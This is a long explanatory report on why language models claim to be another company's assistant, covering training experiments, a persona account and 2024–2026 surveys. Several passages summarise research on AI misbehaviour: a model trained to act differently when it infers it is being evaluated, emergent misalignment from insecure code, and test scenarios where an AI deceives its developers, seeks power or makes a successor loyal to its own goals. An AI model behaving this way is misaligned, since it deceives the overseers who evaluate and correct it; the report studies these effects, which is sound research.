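Berglund and colleagues also noticed that word order matters. A model trained on a statement that a certain man was mayor of a town did not become more likely to name him when asked who the mayor was. If this applies to chatbots, the sentence "ChatGPT is an AI assistant" does not by itself teach a model to complete "This AI assistant's name is". A quotation in which ChatGPT says "I am ChatGPT" has the words in the order a confused assistant would say them. Quoted output might therefore cause more misidentification than the same number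 of tokens of description, though these experiments did not compare the two.

A last experiment shows that further training can spread a behavior described for one chatbot to prompts that name another. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on the descriptions, then used reinforcement learning with a prompt that mentioned Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 for answering in German, though the prompt contained no instruction to use German. Models trained on the descriptions of Pangolin learned to earn the German bonus and used German in 88% of answers, while models without that training never did learn to earn it. Afterwards, the first group tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

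Marks and colleagues describe a later experiment, from 2025, in which Hua and colleagues trained Nvidia's Llama Nemotron model on documents about itself. According to the documents, the model adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. After training, the model added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

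### Whether a label changes the lesson

Most people who quote a chatbot also comment on the quote. They may say that the answer was wrong, that they invented the quote themselves, or that it comes from a novel. Ideally, a model trained on such a page would learn the warning along with the quote.

Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unattributed text that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. When the unattributed text had always agreed with TechNews, the model gave TechNews's version in 98% of cases, and when it had agreed with TechNews three times out of four, in 92%. When it had agreed with each outlet equally often, the figure was 60%, close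 to the 50% expected by chance.

So a model can learn to discount a source if the rest of its training data shows that the source is unreliable. A blogger's remark that ChatGPT got something wrong comes with no such evidence unless other pages supply it. The test also measured only whether the model could recall what a chatbot does. When the team combined the two outlets with tests of behaviour, the early results were inconclusive.

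Evidence from post-training suggests that the surrounding text can greatly change what a model learns from a passage. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code when users ask for ordinary code sometimes become hostile in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues report that this does not happen if the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. The code is the same, but when the user has requested it, it is only evidence that the assistant does what people ask. A frame such as "I asked ChatGPT for the worst possible advice" could have a similar effect on a web page, but this is a guess, because the experiments used chat-format conversations rather than articles containing quotations.

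There is also evidence that models don't keep quoted material separate from what they use in their own answers. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues (2025), who looked for patterns of internal activity that grew stronger in models with emergent misalignment. The pattern with the most control over the bad behaviour was also active on "quotes from morally questionable characters" in pretraining documents. GPT-4o evidently used some of the same internal activity to represent a villain's quoted words and to produce hostile answers of its own. A model can therefore use what it learns from quoted speech in its own answers if later training draws on it, though this doesn't mean that reading villains' words made GPT-4o hostile.

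### Changing what a model reads about AI

Fine-tuning on a small set of documents is an artificial test, since in pretraining the same documents would be diluted among hundreds of billions of other tokens. For *Alignment Pretraining*, a team led by Geodesic Research compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, another on the same text without most pages about AI, and two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. Other language models wrote these documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one version the AI behaved badly, for example by deceiving its developers or seeking power, and in the other it considered such an action and decided against it.

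The team then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. Choosing its own goals counts as misaligned. There were 2,671 questions based on articles, podcasts and blog posts, for which the team had also generated synthetic documents. Another 1,503 were based on textbooks, for which it had generated none. The last column of the table gives results on the article questions after post-training, with a system prompt instructing the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

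| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Pages about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. This effect carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training on about two million conversations and some 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Removing pages about AI helped less, and post-training cut the gap on the article questions from 14 percentage points to 6.

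Documents about badly behaved AI made the base model slightly worse on the article questions, yet after post-training it did better than the unfiltered model. The team suggests that post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. But when they added the documents only in the last 1% of training, the base model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time, and after post-training it still did so 43% of the time, well above the unfiltered model. Timing apparently matters a great deal, and nobody has a good explanation for the pattern. The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be chance.

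The filtering result should be interpreted cautiously. Each question had two options, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. That model also had the strongest tendency of these models to choose an answer because of its position in the list. The researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which moves a model with this tendency toward 50%. Part of the drop from 45% to 31% could therefore have occurred because the filtered model's answers depended more on the content of the options, rather than because it had learned better expectations of AI. This concern doesn't apply to the 9% or the 74%, which are both far from 50%.

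**What the blocklist removed.** The filter was a list of terms in nine categories. Some terms flagged a document on their own: the names of nine AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, 29 AI safety organisations, 32 fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and 151 general AI terms such as "large language models", "RLHF" and "transformer". Others flagged a document only in combination, such as a word for an intelligent machine ("AI", "robot") and a negative word ("dangerous", "kills") anywhere in the text. The filter flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents, and most of those contained such a combination.

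The team wanted to catch all 230 examples of AI misbehaviour in a hand-labelled set while flagging under 10% of the data, and accepted many false alarms to do so. One flagged document was a podcast transcript whose host spent much of the excerpt promoting a free course on networking. An article about electrical transformers would presumably be flagged too. The researchers say a rule this crude is probably unsuitable for real products.

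The list treats quoting, describing and parodying alike. A column in which ChatGPT names OpenAI and a business article about OpenAI's rent would both trigger it. The gardener's post in B would stay if the pasted tomato advice contained none of the listed terms, and so would an article about fish farming that somebody pasted from ChatGPT.

**Hardly any of this text was about ChatGPT.** About 525 of the 550 billion tokens came from a web dataset called DCLM. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, DCLM uses Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2022 and excludes later ones to avoid model-generated text. ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of that period. Those archives also consist largely of older material. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a Common Crawl archive from 2023 contained many versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016.

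Most of the remaining 25 billion tokens came from ClimbMix, a dataset published in 2025, which could include newer pages. But the discussion of AI that the filter removed must have been overwhelmingly about earlier systems, research and science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* is therefore good evidence that descriptions of AI can change how a model behaves, but it provides almost no evidence about quoted ChatGPT answers, because its corpus contained so few.

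It also measured which action a model chose, not which name it gave. Asking the post-trained models for their names would not have helped much. Their post-training data included about 300,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, so a model that claimed to be ChatGPT could have learned to do so from those logs.

The team also tried fiction, which bears on document E. It added public-domain novels, including Huckleberry Finn, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and separately a set of stories about an admirable character with an unusual made-up name. Both had much less effect than the synthetic reports. This might mean that a model treats fiction as weaker evidence about real assistants, but there are more mundane explanations. The stories were mostly plot and scenery, and they rarely involved the high-stakes situations that the test covered.

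### Choosing among characters

Marks and colleagues offer a general account of how such material affects an assistant's behaviour. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including people and AI systems, both real and fictional, because predicting a forum thread or a novel requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the assistant persona. Each training conversation counts as evidence about who the assistant is, making characters who would have given that answer more likely.

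The account applies naturally to names. As an illustration (the equation is not theirs), let c stand for a character that the model might be simulating. The probability that an assistant gives a certain name is then

p(name | assistant context) = Σ_c p(name | c) p(c | assistant context).

The chance that the model gives that name is found by multiplying, for each character, the chance that the model is simulating that character by the chance that the character gives that name, then adding up the results. This assumes that once the character is fixed, the rest of the context doesn't affect the name.

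Embedded output can affect both factors. Quotations in which ChatGPT introduces itself make a ChatGPT-like character more likely to say "ChatGPT". If most conversations with an AI on the web are with ChatGPT, the model is also more likely to simulate that character.

Suppose a base model can respond to the chat template as only one of three characters, and its developer then trains it on a polite, bulleted answer that mentions no names.

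| Character | Chance before training | Chance of giving the polite answer | Chance after training | Chance of saying "I am ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-like assistant | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Assistant with no fixed name | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Human expert | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 |

Before training, the chance that the model calls itself ChatGPT is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.42. Each character's updated chance is its initial chance times its chance of giving the polite answer, divided by the sum of these products for all the characters. The products are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which add up to 0.36. After training, the chance of the name "ChatGPT" is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.65.

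The developer never mentioned ChatGPT, but made the wrong name more likely by rewarding a style that the model associates with ChatGPT. If post-training works at all like this, deleting the word "ChatGPT" from post-training data would not be enough to prevent misidentification. Examples in which the assistant gives its correct name should help a lot, because a ChatGPT-like character would almost never give that name. A system prompt with the correct name has a similar effect within a single conversation.

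Much of the evidence for the account comes from models that generalise in strange ways. Fine-tuning a model to use outdated names for birds can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. A person who used those names probably lived when there were 38. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people, so post-training did not create it.

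### Objections to the account

A commenter on the forum version of *the persona selection model* complained that the account could explain nearly any result. The commenter reasoned that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and undertrained, so if models trained on such code had stayed friendly, that would also have counted as a success. One of the post's authors replied that the code in those experiments looks malicious, not just careless, and that one could hardly have expected the opposite result in the bird example. That example is a good answer, but the commenter is still right that correct predictions made in advance would be worth more than explanations afterwards.

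The same weakness is clearer in the equation, which anyone can fit to any set of names by inventing a character for each one and choosing the weights. The equation is informative only with an independent way to identify the characters, such as the internal direction that Lu and colleagues found.

Another worry is that an assistant may be more than a character. Marks and colleagues discuss this question and leave it open. At one extreme, the model is like a neutral simulation engine, and anything that looks like a goal belongs to the character. At the other, the model has its own goals and merely plays the assistant. A result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is some evidence against the strictest version of the first view. The researchers wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide the task, with heads leading to an easy probability question and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's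 water. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Under the strict view, the assistant's preferences should not influence the user's message. The base model typically showed no such bias.

The account may also fit future models less well. Another commenter argued that large amounts of reinforcement learning will make models so different from text predictors that separating the character from the model will become misleading. Marks and colleagues agree that heavier post-training could have this effect, but didn't notice the account becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

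Misidentification may also have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve characters. Perhaps the model outputs "OpenAI" just because it is the most common continuation of "I am a language model trained by". A single wrong name fits both explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires looking at the model's other behaviour. If the model has taken on a ChatGPT-like character, its style, refusals and stated knowledge cutoff should tend to change along with the name, whereas if it has only memorised a common phrase, the name should change without them.

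## How often models claim to be another company's model

A model misidentifies itself when it claims to be another developer's model or product. For example, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, misidentifies itself when it answers "hi" by introducing itself as Anthropic's Claude. If GPT-4 calls itself GPT-3, that is a mistake but not a misidentification, because OpenAI made both. A model that describes itself only as an AI assistant hasn't misidentified itself either.

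Kimi makes its claim without the user mentioning Claude. A leading question such as "Are you Qwen?" (Qwen is Alibaba's model family) supplies the wrong name, and a model may agree just because it tends to agree with users. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked models which version of Claude they were. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest should have answered that it wasn't Claude, but it was considerably confused, more so than when simply asked which model it was. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar trouble.

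A developer can also assign a name in the system prompt. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), researchers told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were LLaMA, an assistant developed by Meta. The models mostly identified themselves as LLaMA, but occasionally gave answers like "I am an AI model trained by Mistral AI, not Meta AI". A model that calls itself LLaMA here is following an instruction, so its answer isn't evidence that it learned the name in training.

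### Prompts that the tester can't see

A tester who sends only "Who are you?" can't be sure that the model received nothing else. Most tests go through a company that hosts the model or forwards requests to it, and that company can add its own system prompt.

A hidden prompt can cause a model to claim to be another company's model. *Which model are you*, published by Opper, a company that runs discussions between models, quotes an answer in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 called itself Grok and cited its system prompt as the reason. A model's account of its own prompt isn't proof, but Haiku 4.5 identified itself correctly in 99.9% of answers in *Data Explorer*, a set of test results from ZenMux, which sells access to many models. Something in Opper's setup is therefore a likelier source of the name than Haiku's training.

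A system message can also mask a false claim. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, received many complaints about models that misidentified themselves. According to 16x Eval, which makes software for testing models, OpenRouter responded by adding a default system message with the model's name, which would usually hide a wrong name learned in training.

Testers can look for hidden prompts by checking the token count, because a one-word message should use only a few tokens. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found that OpenRouter charged for 1,247 input tokens when he asked Grok 4.7 for today's date, and for 12 when he asked GPT-4o. But five other models, including GPT-5.5, gave the correct date although OpenRouter charged for only 11 or 12 tokens. Somebody must have supplied the date without it appearing on the bill, and they could supply a name the same way.

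Providers sometimes mislabel models, so a survey that relies on their labels can count a correct self-identification as a mistake. One provider on OpenRouter offered a model labeled as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the model identified itself as Google's Gemma 4. Parikh asked it 96 questions such as "Name a color", four times each, and compared its one-word answers with those of 94 known models. Gemma 4 was the best match and Maverick came 91st. The token charges also fitted Gemma 4.

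### Li and colleagues' count in 2024

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked 27 models up to 77 questions about their identity. They questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and models from Chinese-speaking countries in English, and stopped once another language model judged an answer to be confused. They report that 7 models (25.93%) gave a confused answer, though other passages in the paper imply 6 or 8.

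Their definition of confusion covers misidentification, vague self-descriptions and claims to abilities that a model lacks, but in 63% of the cases they observed, the model named the wrong creator. They found almost no plain claims of the form "I am ChatGPT", which they put down to developers fixing errors that had attracted publicity. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek that had once named OpenAI as its developer, answered everything correctly.

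Li and colleagues then tested whether the confused models were copies of the models they claimed to be. They gave the models the same questions and measured how often each one used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. If pᵢ and qᵢ are two models' rates for part of speech i, the distance between the models is

d = √(Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²).

Suppose nouns, verbs and adjectives make up 25%, 15% and 8% of one model's words, and 28%, 11% and 8% of another's. The distance between the two models is √(3² + 4² + 0²), or 5 percentage points. Two sizes of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart on the paper's scale, while the confused models were much further from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues concluded that these were distinct models and that the wrong names were hallucinations.

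This is reasonable evidence that nobody was simply reselling ChatGPT under a new name. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. A few thousand ChatGPT answers could teach a model to call itself ChatGPT while the rest of its training determined how many nouns it used. The measure was also unstable. DeepSeek and Yi-34B, which come from different companies, looked alike on one set of questions and quite different on another. And the study assumed that developers were acting in good faith.

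### Two surveys from 2026

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, is a much larger survey. It called each of 102 models 56 times, using 32 prompts in English and Chinese and no system prompt. It excluded 25 other models, including Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, because every available host added hidden text.

The post's results section counts 38 models that claimed at least once to be another company's model and 64 that always identified themselves correctly. The introduction gives 36 instead of 38, but 38 (37% of the models) is probably right, because 38 and 64 add up to the total of 102. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39% and Step 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, at 27%.

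A program found these claims by searching for the names of other models and companies, both in the answers and in the reasoning that some models write before answering. This raises the problem of use and mention again, because "I am not ChatGPT" contains "ChatGPT", and the post doesn't mention any check for denials. So some of the reported claims may be correct answers, particularly in long reasoning where a model compares itself with others.

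A second LessWrong survey later in 2026 covered 190 models. Each model answered eight short questions five times in each of eight languages, giving 320 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, extracted the claimed name or creator from each answer. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. The median model did so in under 1% of its answers, but about 8% of all answers were wrong.

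These figures are consistent because they are three summaries of the same data. In a hypothetical group of ten models that give 320 answers each, four never give a wrong name, four give one twice, one gives one 56 times, and one gives one 192 times. Six of the ten models, or 60%, are wrong at least once. The median model is wrong twice, or in 0.6% of its answers. In total, 256 of the 3,200 answers are wrong, or 8%, and two models produce 248 of them.

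The 60% depends heavily on how many questions the survey asked. If a model gives a wrong name with probability q each time, independently, the chance that it does so at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.3%, that is 62% with 320 answers but only 15% with 56. So the rise from 37% of models in March to 60% later in the year doesn't mean models got worse. In reality, errors cluster on particular questions and languages, so adding a language can reveal more errors than repeating an English question.

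Errors by the automated judge also affect the 60% figure much more than the 8% figure. If GPT-4o-mini marked only one correct answer in 1,000 as wrong, the share of wrong answers would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, but by the same formula, 27% of models with a perfect record would appear to have given a wrong name at least once. When a model has a single recorded error, a human needs to check it before anyone treats it as strong evidence.

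Neither figure measures how often users encounter a wrong name, because the survey gave every model the same number of questions regardless of how many people use it, and many real products have a system prompt that states the correct name.

### Which names, and in which languages

Most of the wrong names in the 190-model survey were ChatGPT or Claude. The same two companies lead in the ZenMux data from late 2026, which cover 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. In 8.2% of the answers, a model named another company, most often OpenAI, followed by Anthropic and then Google. ZenMux doesn't explain how it screened for hidden prompts, so the close match with the earlier 8% might be partly luck.

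Leading questions produced a different ranking of names. The 190-model survey asked models whether they were named models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Qwen, and included three invented names to measure how readily a model agrees with anything. More models accepted Qwen than any other name, and hardly any accepted Llama or Mistral. Agreement evidently measures something other than which name a model would volunteer.

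Models also differ in whether they stick to one wrong name. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name in the 190-model survey, it was Claude about 95% to 100% of the time. The Instruct versions of OLMo named ChatGPT with similar consistency. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88% of its answers but spread them over more than a dozen identities, none of which made up half of the wrong names. ZenMux's figures vary in the same way. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's wrong claims that named the company it claimed most often.

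| Model | Correct | Named another company | Most common wrong company | Its share of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8% | 77% | OpenAI | over 99% |
| LongCat 2.5 preview | 10% | 78% | Anthropic | 53% |
| Tencent Hy3 preview | 32% | 66% | Anthropic | 44% |
| Ring 2.6 1T | 18% | 0% | none | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.5% | 3% | DeepSeek | 93% |

The first three models account for about 55% of wrong claims in ZenMux's data. LongCat, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, used over 40 names, including Ford and Starlink. Ring, from the Chinese lab inclusionAI, identified itself correctly nearly as rarely as LongCat did, but it almost always gave no name or declined to answer. The two would score about the same in a survey that counted only correct answers.

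Consistent use of one wrong name is better evidence of a specific influence in training than 40 different wrong names. It doesn't identify the influence, though, because quoted chats, pasted articles and distillation could all produce the same name.

Newer models are often better at identifying themselves, but not always. ZenMux recorded no errors for Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, but accuracy fell from 97% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 8% for V4.1 Flash.

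In the 190-model survey, models gave the fewest wrong names when asked in English and the most when asked in Japanese. The models ZenMux tested were correct most often in simplified Chinese (90.7%) and least often in Korean (80.7%), with English in between. Many of them came from Chinese companies, which may explain the high score in Chinese. Single models can vary far more between languages than these averages do. Tencent's Hy3 preview was correct in 98% of answers in simplified Chinese and 1% in French. Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese.

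Claude Opus 4.8 shows the opposite pattern. In the 190-model survey, it gave wrong names only when asked in Chinese. ZenMux found that it named itself correctly in 67% of its answers in simplified Chinese and at least 93% in every other language. Opus 4.8 also gave significantly more wrong names when accessed through Google's cloud service than directly through Anthropic, although the survey had screened both for hidden prompts.

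The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show the risk of drawing conclusions from one survey. In the March survey, which used only English and Chinese, it gave wrong names only to Chinese questions. ZenMux found it correct in every Chinese answer and wrong or evasive in 16% of French ones. Judging by ZenMux's totals, that is 18 French answers, and Sonnet 4.6 also claimed to come from Mistral, a French company, about 18 times. ZenMux doesn't break down the names by language, but these are very likely mostly the same answers.

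A model that gives another company's model name can also be partly right, because companies sometimes build their models on top of others. Writer, an American developer, says its Palmyra x6 is based on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If Palmyra called itself GLM, a survey that compared the answer with the official name would count this as an error, though most people would want to know about the connection.

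### Longer conversations

The two LessWrong surveys mostly measured the first answer in a conversation, which doesn't show how firmly a model will hold to a name. In some cases in the March survey, the model was then told its real name. Qwen3.5 Plus, which had claimed to be Google's, corrected itself immediately. Kimi K2.5 replied in one run that it would be skeptical, and in another that it would have to take the correction seriously because it couldn't inspect its own weights.

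Longer questioning can also produce claims that a short question doesn't. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models with up to 12 indirect prompts, such as asking how a museum label reading "This creation was developed by" would continue. They held ten conversations per prompt, each with up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. The share of conversations with a direct wrong claim ranged from 0 to 82% across models and was highest for MiniMax-M2.5.

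Kimi K2.6 made direct wrong claims in 11% of these conversations, but never named another company in ZenMux's data. Krishna and Jain's results probably come closer to measuring how easily someone can talk a model into giving a wrong name. Several of their prompts invite fiction, including one in which a film detective announces who built the model. They used a Gemini model as a judge to separate direct claims from guesses and role-play, but when they checked some of its verdicts by hand, they found it did this inconsistently.

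Comparing versions is more informative because both versions were given the same prompts. Direct wrong claims fell from 61% with Kimi K2.5 to 11% with K2.6, and from 74% with Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% with Qwen3.6-Plus. The near-zero score for Grok 4.1 Fast is harder to interpret because Krishna and Jain reached the models through OpenRouter, where the March survey had found hidden prompts on every available host of Grok 4.1.

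Wrong names seem even more common when software agents have to fill in a model name. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) collected 16,925 such declarations from 15 models, and 7,854 (46%) named a model other than the one writing. That share includes more than claims to be another company's model. Six of the ten most common wrong entries were old models that no provider still served, and two were placeholders, one of them a single letter. The 46% would also include an OpenAI model that entered the name of an older OpenAI model.

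## Whether embedded text explains why models say they are ChatGPT

A popular explanation for misidentification is that the web is full of ChatGPT, so a model trained on the web comes to treat "ChatGPT" as the usual name for an AI assistant. If people's quotations and discussions of ChatGPT are to blame, the argument needs five premises:

1. Web data contains a lot of text in which the AI assistant is ChatGPT.
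2. Models learn this association.
3. Post-training often fixes a model's own name only weakly.
4. A model whose name is weakly fixed gives the commonest name in its data.
5. Much of the association comes from people quoting and discussing ChatGPT, as opposed to transcripts and pasted output.

The first four could all be true even if quotations contributed almost nothing, because crawls also pick up whole conversations with ChatGPT and articles that people pasted from it.

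### Grok and DeepSeek V3

Grok's refusal citing OpenAI's "use case policy" appeared in December 2023, as xAI was releasing the chatbot to paying X users. The Hindu reports that in another screenshot, Grok told a user to contact OpenAI's support team. Some users suspected that xAI had used OpenAI's code. Igor Babuschkin, who attributed the problem to ChatGPT outputs on the web, replied that Grok contained no OpenAI code. He said the problem was very rare and that xAI would fix it in later versions.

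Code was an unlikely cause, since the program that trains a model doesn't contain a chatbot's refusals. Babuschkin's denial doesn't rule out that xAI used some conversations with ChatGPT, which do contain refusals, in post-training.

Grok's case is the easiest of the well-known ones to explain by people quoting ChatGPT. People liked to post ChatGPT's refusals, and Yang and Menczer judged that about three quarters of the Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's stock phrase belonged to people. But refusals also appear in transcripts and in tweets from carelessly run bots. Grok didn't call itself ChatGPT in these screenshots, and it could have learned the sentence about OpenAI's policy as a standard way to refuse, without learning anything about its own name.

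In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 told a user that it was "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture", according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. When AI researcher Lucas Beyer sampled eight answers, the model called itself ChatGPT in five and DeepSeek-V3 in three. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 86%. The March 2026 survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found a rate of 16% for V3, but some of its questions contained the model's correct name.

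DeepSeek-V3's answer about which model it was was easy to change. Simon Willison writes in *DeepSeek v3* that when he first asked what model it was, it answered that it was based on GPT-4. When he asked "what deepseek model are you?", it correctly answered DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek's explanation was that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Like xAI's statement, this concerned pretraining, so it doesn't show what was in the post-training data. The mention of GPT-4 doesn't help much either, because it only dates the source text to March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, or later. That fits web pages and deliberately collected conversations equally well.

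### Does a model fall back on the commonest name?

The web contains a lot of text about ChatGPT, though no published count separates text in which ChatGPT is the speaker from text that merely mentions it. Nearly any recent model can identify ChatGPT as OpenAI's assistant, but learning this fact does not mean a model will use it in answers about itself. In the experiments on invented chatbots, models were much worse at acting on descriptions than at reciting them.

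There is good evidence that training often fixes a model's own name only weakly. Willison got V3 to name itself correctly by adding just one word. In ZenMux's tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly always named itself correctly and V4.1 Flash rarely did. The web can't have changed enough between the two releases to cause this difference, so DeepSeek must have changed something else, probably in post-training. However, that change could have only removed the correct name, for example if DeepSeek used fewer examples containing it, and "OpenAI" could still have come from the web.

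The premise that models give the most common name fits the evidence less well, though it does fit some answers in Chinese. In the March survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced itself in Chinese as ChatGPT on one prompt and as DeepSeek on another, and Neowin mentions that Google's Gemini Pro once identified itself as Wenxin, the Chinese company Baidu's model. Developers usually distil from models that are better than their own, so it would be odd if Anthropic had trained Claude on DeepSeek's answers. A more natural explanation is that these models were trained on a lot of Chinese text about Chinese assistants.

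The Kimi models don't fit the embedded-text explanation. In the 190-model survey, 95% to 100% of the wrong names from Kimi K2 and K2.5 were Claude, although ChatGPT is surely the more common name on the web. The survey used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likelier names by raising every probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling. Even so, a 95% share implies odds of 19^0.7 to 1, or about 7.9 to 1, before this adjustment, so Claude would still need about 89% of the probability that the model assigns to wrong names. It is hard to believe that Claude accounts for 89% of the assistant names on the web.

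A developer might have trained its model not to say "ChatGPT", since that mistake was well known by 2025. Suppose the web text is 70% ChatGPT, 20% Claude and 10% everything else. Without ChatGPT, Claude makes up two thirds of what remains, or about 73% after the temperature adjustment if we treat the rest as one name. This is closer to 95% but still well short of it, so something else probably also led Kimi to say "Claude".

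### How much comes from quotations

To test the last premise, we would need to know how many documents of each kind are in the training data and how much an average document of each kind changes the model's answer. If the effects simply add up, the share due to quotation and description is

share = (n_q e_q + n_d e_d) / (n_q e_q + n_d e_d + n_t e_t + n_p e_p),

where n is a number of documents, e is the effect of one document on the tendency to say "ChatGPT", and the letters stand for quoted, described, transcript and pasted. The numbers below are invented, and the table leaves out parodies.

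| Kind of text | Documents | Effect of one document | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted output | 300,000 | 1 | 300,000 |
| Described output | 600,000 | 0.2 | 120,000 |
| Transcripts | 50,000 | 10 | 500,000 |
| Pasted output | 500,000 | 0.1 | 50,000 |

Here quotations and descriptions supply 420,000 of 970,000, or 43%. If a transcript has an effect of 3 instead of 10, their share rises to 68%. Nobody has measured any of these eight numbers for a real training set, so the claim that quotation supplies most of the association is a guess.

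Either quotations or transcripts could contribute more to models saying they are ChatGPT. People tend to quote a chatbot when it says something about itself, so quotations probably contain "trained by OpenAI" more often than ordinary conversations do. But transcripts look much more like the chat template in which a new assistant has to answer. Pasted articles probably matter least for the name, because most never mention ChatGPT and their authors have a reason to delete it when they do, though the articles could still teach the style.

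A reader of the March survey commented that some models trained on data from before 2022 claim to be Siri or Alexa if their post-training contains no name. Few people posted long conversations with Siri or published its answers as their own articles. Nearly everything written about Siri was news, reviews and jokes, with the occasional quoted line. If such a model did call itself Siri, that would be good evidence that a model can learn to use a name from descriptions and short quotations, without many transcripts.

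But the commenter named no models and gave no data, so the claim is only an anecdote. It would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could take a base model trained on old text, post-train it on human-written conversations that name no assistant, and ask it who it is. The base models from *Alignment Pretraining* would work, but they would need new post-training without the ChatGPT logs.

### Rival explanations

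A model may also say it is ChatGPT because its developer trained it on other assistants' answers after pretraining. In distillation, the developer collects these answers itself, usually from one stronger model. It can also download public collections of conversations, perhaps without checking which assistants produced them. Alternatively, the model may never have learned a stable identity and may name whichever company comes up. These explanations and the one based on transcripts in the crawl lead to somewhat different predictions.

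| Source of the wrong name | Consistency | Language | Release date | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation and description on the web | Mostly the best-known assistant | Varies with what people discuss in each language | ChatGPT first, more names as other assistants become famous | Well-known phrases, perhaps exaggerated |
| Transcripts in crawls | Mostly the assistant whose chats people post | Follows the language of the posted chats | Appears some months after an assistant's release | Close to the assistant's real answers |
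| Assistants' outputs in post-training data | One name or a few, depending on the datasets | Strongest in the datasets' languages | Old names can persist if developers reuse old datasets | Close to the real answers, even on other subjects |
| Distillation | Usually one name | Strongest in the languages of the collected answers | Can change suddenly when the developer changes teacher | Close to the teacher's |
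| No stable identity | Many names | Worst where identity training was thin | Improves as identity training does | No particular resemblance |

LongCat, with its dozens of names, clearly has no stable identity. Claude's answers in Chinese look more like an effect of web text, though a Chinese post-training dataset could produce the same pattern. Qwen2.5 makes errors in other languages but not in Chinese, as one would expect if Alibaba did most of its identity training in Chinese.

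Release dates are of limited use for distinguishing between the explanations, because every explanation predicts that claims to be ChatGPT began after November 2022. Likewise, web text about Claude, transcripts of Claude and opportunities to distil Claude all grew at about the same time.

OLMo's consistent claims to be ChatGPT don't identify the cause either, since they could come from pretraining on a web where ChatGPT dominates or from post-training on ChatGPT's answers. Both can also contribute. A few thousand ChatGPT-like answers in post-training could make a model more likely to take on a character whose name it learned from newspapers during pretraining.

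### Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and a screenshot of it claiming to be Claude soon spread online. The next day, researchers asked K3 directly who it was, using an empty system prompt, in an experiment later posted on LessWrong. It answered Claude in 4 of 10 runs and Kimi in the other 6. None of the six other models in the experiment claimed another identity.

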